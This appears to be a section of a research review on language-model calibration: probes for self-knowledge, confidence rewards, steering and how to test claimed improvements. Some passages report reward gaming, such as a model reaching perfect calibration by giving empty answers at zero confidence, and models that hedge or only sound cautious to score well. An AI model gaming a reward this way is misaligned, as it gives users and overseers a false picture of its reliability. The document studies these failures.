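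Comparing models on their own mistakes is a more direct test. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether a given model would answer MMLU questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers, including Llama's own, more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

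Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared activations instead. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on different models' activations for the same questions. Every probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. Overall, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe trained on another model's activations could do well by predicting whether that model would answer correctly.

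The researchers therefore also tested the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This makes sense if any capable reader can see how difficult a mathematics problem is, while only the model's own activations show whether it has retained a given fact.

The factual advantage is probably smaller than it appears. On these questions, any sign that the other model knows the answer misleads the outside probe and worsens its predictions. Still, we wouldn't expect a consistent gap if the activations contained only information about the question.

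Outside evidence can predict a model's failures better than this private information. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested six models on recalling names. For each model, the average failure rate of the other five on an item was a better predictor of failure than any probe on the model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues measured what a trained probe can extract and didn't ask the models how confident they were, so it remains open whether a model's stated confidence uses any of the private information about its factual memory.

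## Training models to state uncertainty and checking what they learned

If a model's activations contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out, developers could try to train the model to express that information. Several methods make stated confidence much more accurate, but it can improve without the model using the information in its activations. The model may instead have learned to recognize topics it does badly on, or simply to state lower confidence.

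### A reward for an honest number

Right-or-wrong grading ignores whatever confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for it. Their model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of where it might have gone wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2 .$$

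At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, the same answers earn 0.75 and lose 0.25. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$, so the model maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability. That score is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does better by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.01 for an answer with a 10% chance.

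However, improving accuracy adds less reward on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward, and raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. The ordinary reward would add 0.10 in both cases.

The reward for correct answers is essential because, without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without this reward, it reached perfect calibration with zero accuracy by giving empty or trivial answers and stating zero confidence in them.

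The choice of squared error also matters, because under a logarithmic penalty a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, whereas it got 34.4% right when trained with the squared penalty. The logarithmic penalty didn't cause this problem on ordinary questions, where it made the model only slightly less accurate.

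### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. In a separate run, they trained the model on mathematics problems. The table gives results for the training domain and averages for other kinds of questions.

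| Training | Accuracy, same domain | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other domains | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
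| Mathematics, confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy and roughly halved calibration error in other domains, though 0.21 is still a large error. Discrimination also improved, so the model hadn't merely learned to give lower numbers. But the gain on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because the answer-token probabilities of the model trained with the ordinary reward had an AUROC of 0.72 there, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the newly trained stated confidence.

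Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the model trained with the confidence reward skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained with the ordinary reward added an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' solutions. Including the analysis helped small classifiers, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without it. This suggests that a capable classifier can find the same evidence of errors in the solution alone.

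The trained model's confidence scores could still be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but were often higher in other domains.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts reasoning, when it has no answer to judge. *CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence both before reasoning and after answering, with a different target for each. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. The target before reasoning is the success rate, 0.75, in every attempt, because the model can't yet predict which attempts will succeed. The target after answering is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other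 two.

When the researchers trained both numbers at once, the model soon used only a handful of values for its initial confidence. The reinforcement learning algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, but the target for the initial confidence is the same for every attempt, so its reward varied little. The researchers therefore trained the initial confidence alone for the first 100 or 400 steps, depending on the model.

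The table shows results for the final confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy on that set as its confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
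| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

The lowest calibration error on mathematics among single-confidence methods was 0.059. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the same mathematics problems, so these figures probably make all the methods look slightly better than they are, but this doesn't affect the other three sets. On trivia questions, the model's confidence was much more useful than a constant confidence. It was slightly worse than a constant on GPQA and far worse on SimpleQA, although its calibration error on both was lower than that of any single-confidence method the researchers tried.

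To check whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, so that the initial confidence had to predict the outcome of one attempt and the final confidence the overall success rate. Calibration error rose in all six comparisons outside mathematics. The comparison is cleaner for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its first training stage lasted 400 steps in both the original and swapped versions. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the first stage lasted 100 steps in the original version and 400 in the swapped one.

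Reasoning changed the model's confidence in the right direction, but not by much. Outside mathematics, it raised the smaller model's confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

### Turning confident errors into doubtful ones

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, measure how training changes a model's confidence in its wrong answers. Their reward is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the same reward as before because $1-(1-q)^2=2q-q^2$. On factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

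A model could achieve much of this by stating 36% every time, since it would make no confident errors. But its Brier score would be 0.230, while the trained model's was 0.166. A score that low is possible only if the trained model tended to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

How many errors remained above 0.5 is less clear, because one table gives 34.9% and another, which compares the method with others, gives 3.2%. The paper describes classifying errors both by the stated number and by a model's judgement of the reasoning text, and the 34.9% figure may be based on the model's judgement.

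The same comparison includes alternatives to reinforcement learning that need less compute. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced calibration error to between 0.166 and 0.185, but more than half of the wrong answers still had confidence above 0.5. Training the model to imitate suitable confidence labels reduced that proportion to between 7% and 9%, but lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 27.4%.

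Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer and $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p-2$ without it, so writing the marker raises the expected reward when $p$ is below about 57%.

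After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but better reasoning may have contributed little to this. The share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, and accuracy among those responses was about 30% before training and 29% afterwards.

### Numbers the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalize confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this is a serious restriction. Before training, three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

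Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states a particular number, $\eta_i$ the raw score behind that probability, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating the number, and $J$ the average reward over all numbers. The pressure to state the number more often is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J) .$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 30% or 95% confidence. The pressure towards 30% is about 0.0004 if the model states 30% once in 1,000 replies, and 0.038, or about 90 times as strong, if it does so once in ten.

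When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but the model kept stating only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only about 10% lower. In the paper's main results, the reward raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. The paper's explanation, that the model merely moved between a few common values to get the average right and that its AUROC didn't rise during training, is therefore too strong. Using few values may limit what the model learns, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

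To address this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They select equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

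| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Confidence reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning, then confidence reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination worked best. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved calibration error outside mathematics, but it made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect this if the model had learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions without getting better at judging its answers.

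### Setting the number from outside

Miao and Ungar change a model's stated confidence without retraining it. They had found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, so they use the accuracy signal to adjust the stated confidence. Their accuracy probe first estimates how likely the model is to solve a question. In a separate run, they ask the model only for its confidence and push its activations along the stated-confidence direction far enough that the answer should match the probe's estimate.

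To find the right strength for each question, they try many strengths on other questions and record the average confidence each produces. For example, a push of −0.5 lowered Llama's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 29%. If the probe estimates a 29% chance of success on a new problem, a push of about −0.5 is appropriate.

They report a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration, but the published figures, all for mathematics problems, range more widely. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama (about 4.0 times), from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral (about 10.6 times) and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen (about 3.4 times). Errors on individual questions fell less, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the calibration measure. Llama's average error per question fell from 20.2 points before steering to 10.5 afterwards. Each confidence is an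 average of 50 replies, so a user who asked once would get a less reliable number.

With steering, a model can state an accurate estimate, but it relies on the researchers' software to connect the estimate to its words. A program could display the probe's estimate without steering the model. The method also depends on the probe being accurate on new kinds of questions. The stated-confidence direction from mathematics problems shifted confidence on three other sets of questions, but Miao and Ungar report calibration for the complete method only on mathematics, and they don't report AUROC.

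### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models answered without reasoning, so the researchers could define accuracy as the probability a model gave to the right option. They also measured *output consistency*, which is how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong:

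$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. The two measures can differ sharply, as these examples with four options show.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the others | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

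A model that bases its confidence on consistency will be equally confident in the first and third cases.

The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were not in the training data. After training, the models' confidence, which the researchers measured with a probe, had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.04 for the untrained models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that figure used the confidence they stated in words.

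On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it consistently picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The difference seems to depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered whole subjects, such as ophthalmology, that were missing from the training data. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency too. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence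 tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy.

Consistency tracking also appeared early in training. On science and medicine, accuracy tracking came later and only for the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads out a property of its own state, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because an observer could also learn from past results which topics the model is good at. So in these experiments, the information that carried over to new topics was about how settled the model's answer was, not directly about whether it was right.

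This is still useful for a model that is usually right when its answers are consistent. Across the science and medical tests, the correlation with consistency was only about 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. But consistency can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues trained probes that detected such errors better than chance, even on a new set of questions, so Yax and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in suggesting that these errors may not be detectable from inside the model at all.

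*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between samples. On 100 trivia questions, the stated confidence of two models not trained to report it had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three more samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are very uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors.

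It is unclear how far the finding about consistency applies to reasoning models trained with a confidence reward. Damani and colleagues didn't report separate results for consistent errors, so much of the improvement they found in other domains could come from consistency.

### How to judge a claimed improvement

A fair test compares the trained model with the original model, and with a version of the original whose confidence has been rescaled using separate questions. Rescaling takes little compute and can correct confidence that is too high on average. If training does no better than rescaling, there is little reason to think it taught the model anything about individual answers.

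The test should include several new domains where the model's accuracy differs, with separate results for each. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, all the models that Damani and colleagues tested got about 90% right. The model trained with the ordinary reward looked well calibrated there only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. When training fails to carry over, confidence is reliable in the familiar domain but not elsewhere. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge mathematics answers. It had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, but 0.33 and 0.55 on other questions.

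A model with low calibration error and an AUROC near 0.5 has learned its average accuracy and little else. In *CALIBER*'s comparison, one 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an excellent calibration error of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score of 0.143 was about what it would have got by stating 83% confidence every time.

Confidence scores may have a good AUROC only because they track how consistently the model answers. To check this, a tester can sample ten answers to each question and keep only the questions on which all ten agree. If the scores are just as high for the wrong answers in this group as for the right ones, they don't help identify consistent errors. This check needs a large test. Among 200 answers, Meyer and colleagues found six errors on which all the samples agreed. At that rate, a tester would need over 3,000 answers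 to collect 100 such errors.

When a model learns to hedge, its hedging should be checked separately, because lower average confidence can look like greater self-knowledge. The earlier hypothetical model, for example, gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones right.

| Model | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
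| Learned to hedge | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Learned to tell the groups apart | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 |

Both trained models lower their average confidence by 30 points. The easy questions expose the hedging model, because its confidence drops on them when it shouldn't. So a tester should include questions that the model nearly always gets right and check that its confidence on them stays high.

The last model in the table could also be hedging in a less obvious way. If all the easy questions are about geography and all the hard ones are about medicine, it may just be stating lower confidence on every medical question. Its AUROC is 0.81 overall but 0.50 within each subject. Calculating AUROC separately for each subject would reveal this, and so would adding some easy medical questions and some hard geography ones.

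Training can also make a model's reasoning trace sound more cautious without lowering the model's internal confidence. To check for this, a tester can score how decisive the trace sounds and sample several answers to each question, both before and after training. If the trained model writes "perhaps" about as often when its answers agree as when they don't, it has learned a cautious style.

Finally, the tester should ask for confidence in several equivalent ways. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing the answers, stated confidence moved by an average of 0.043 to 0.084. If answers were trusted only when stated confidence was above 0.8, the rewording changed whether 4% to 9% of them were trusted. If an improvement disappears when the request is reworded, the model has probably learned to respond to a particular prompt.
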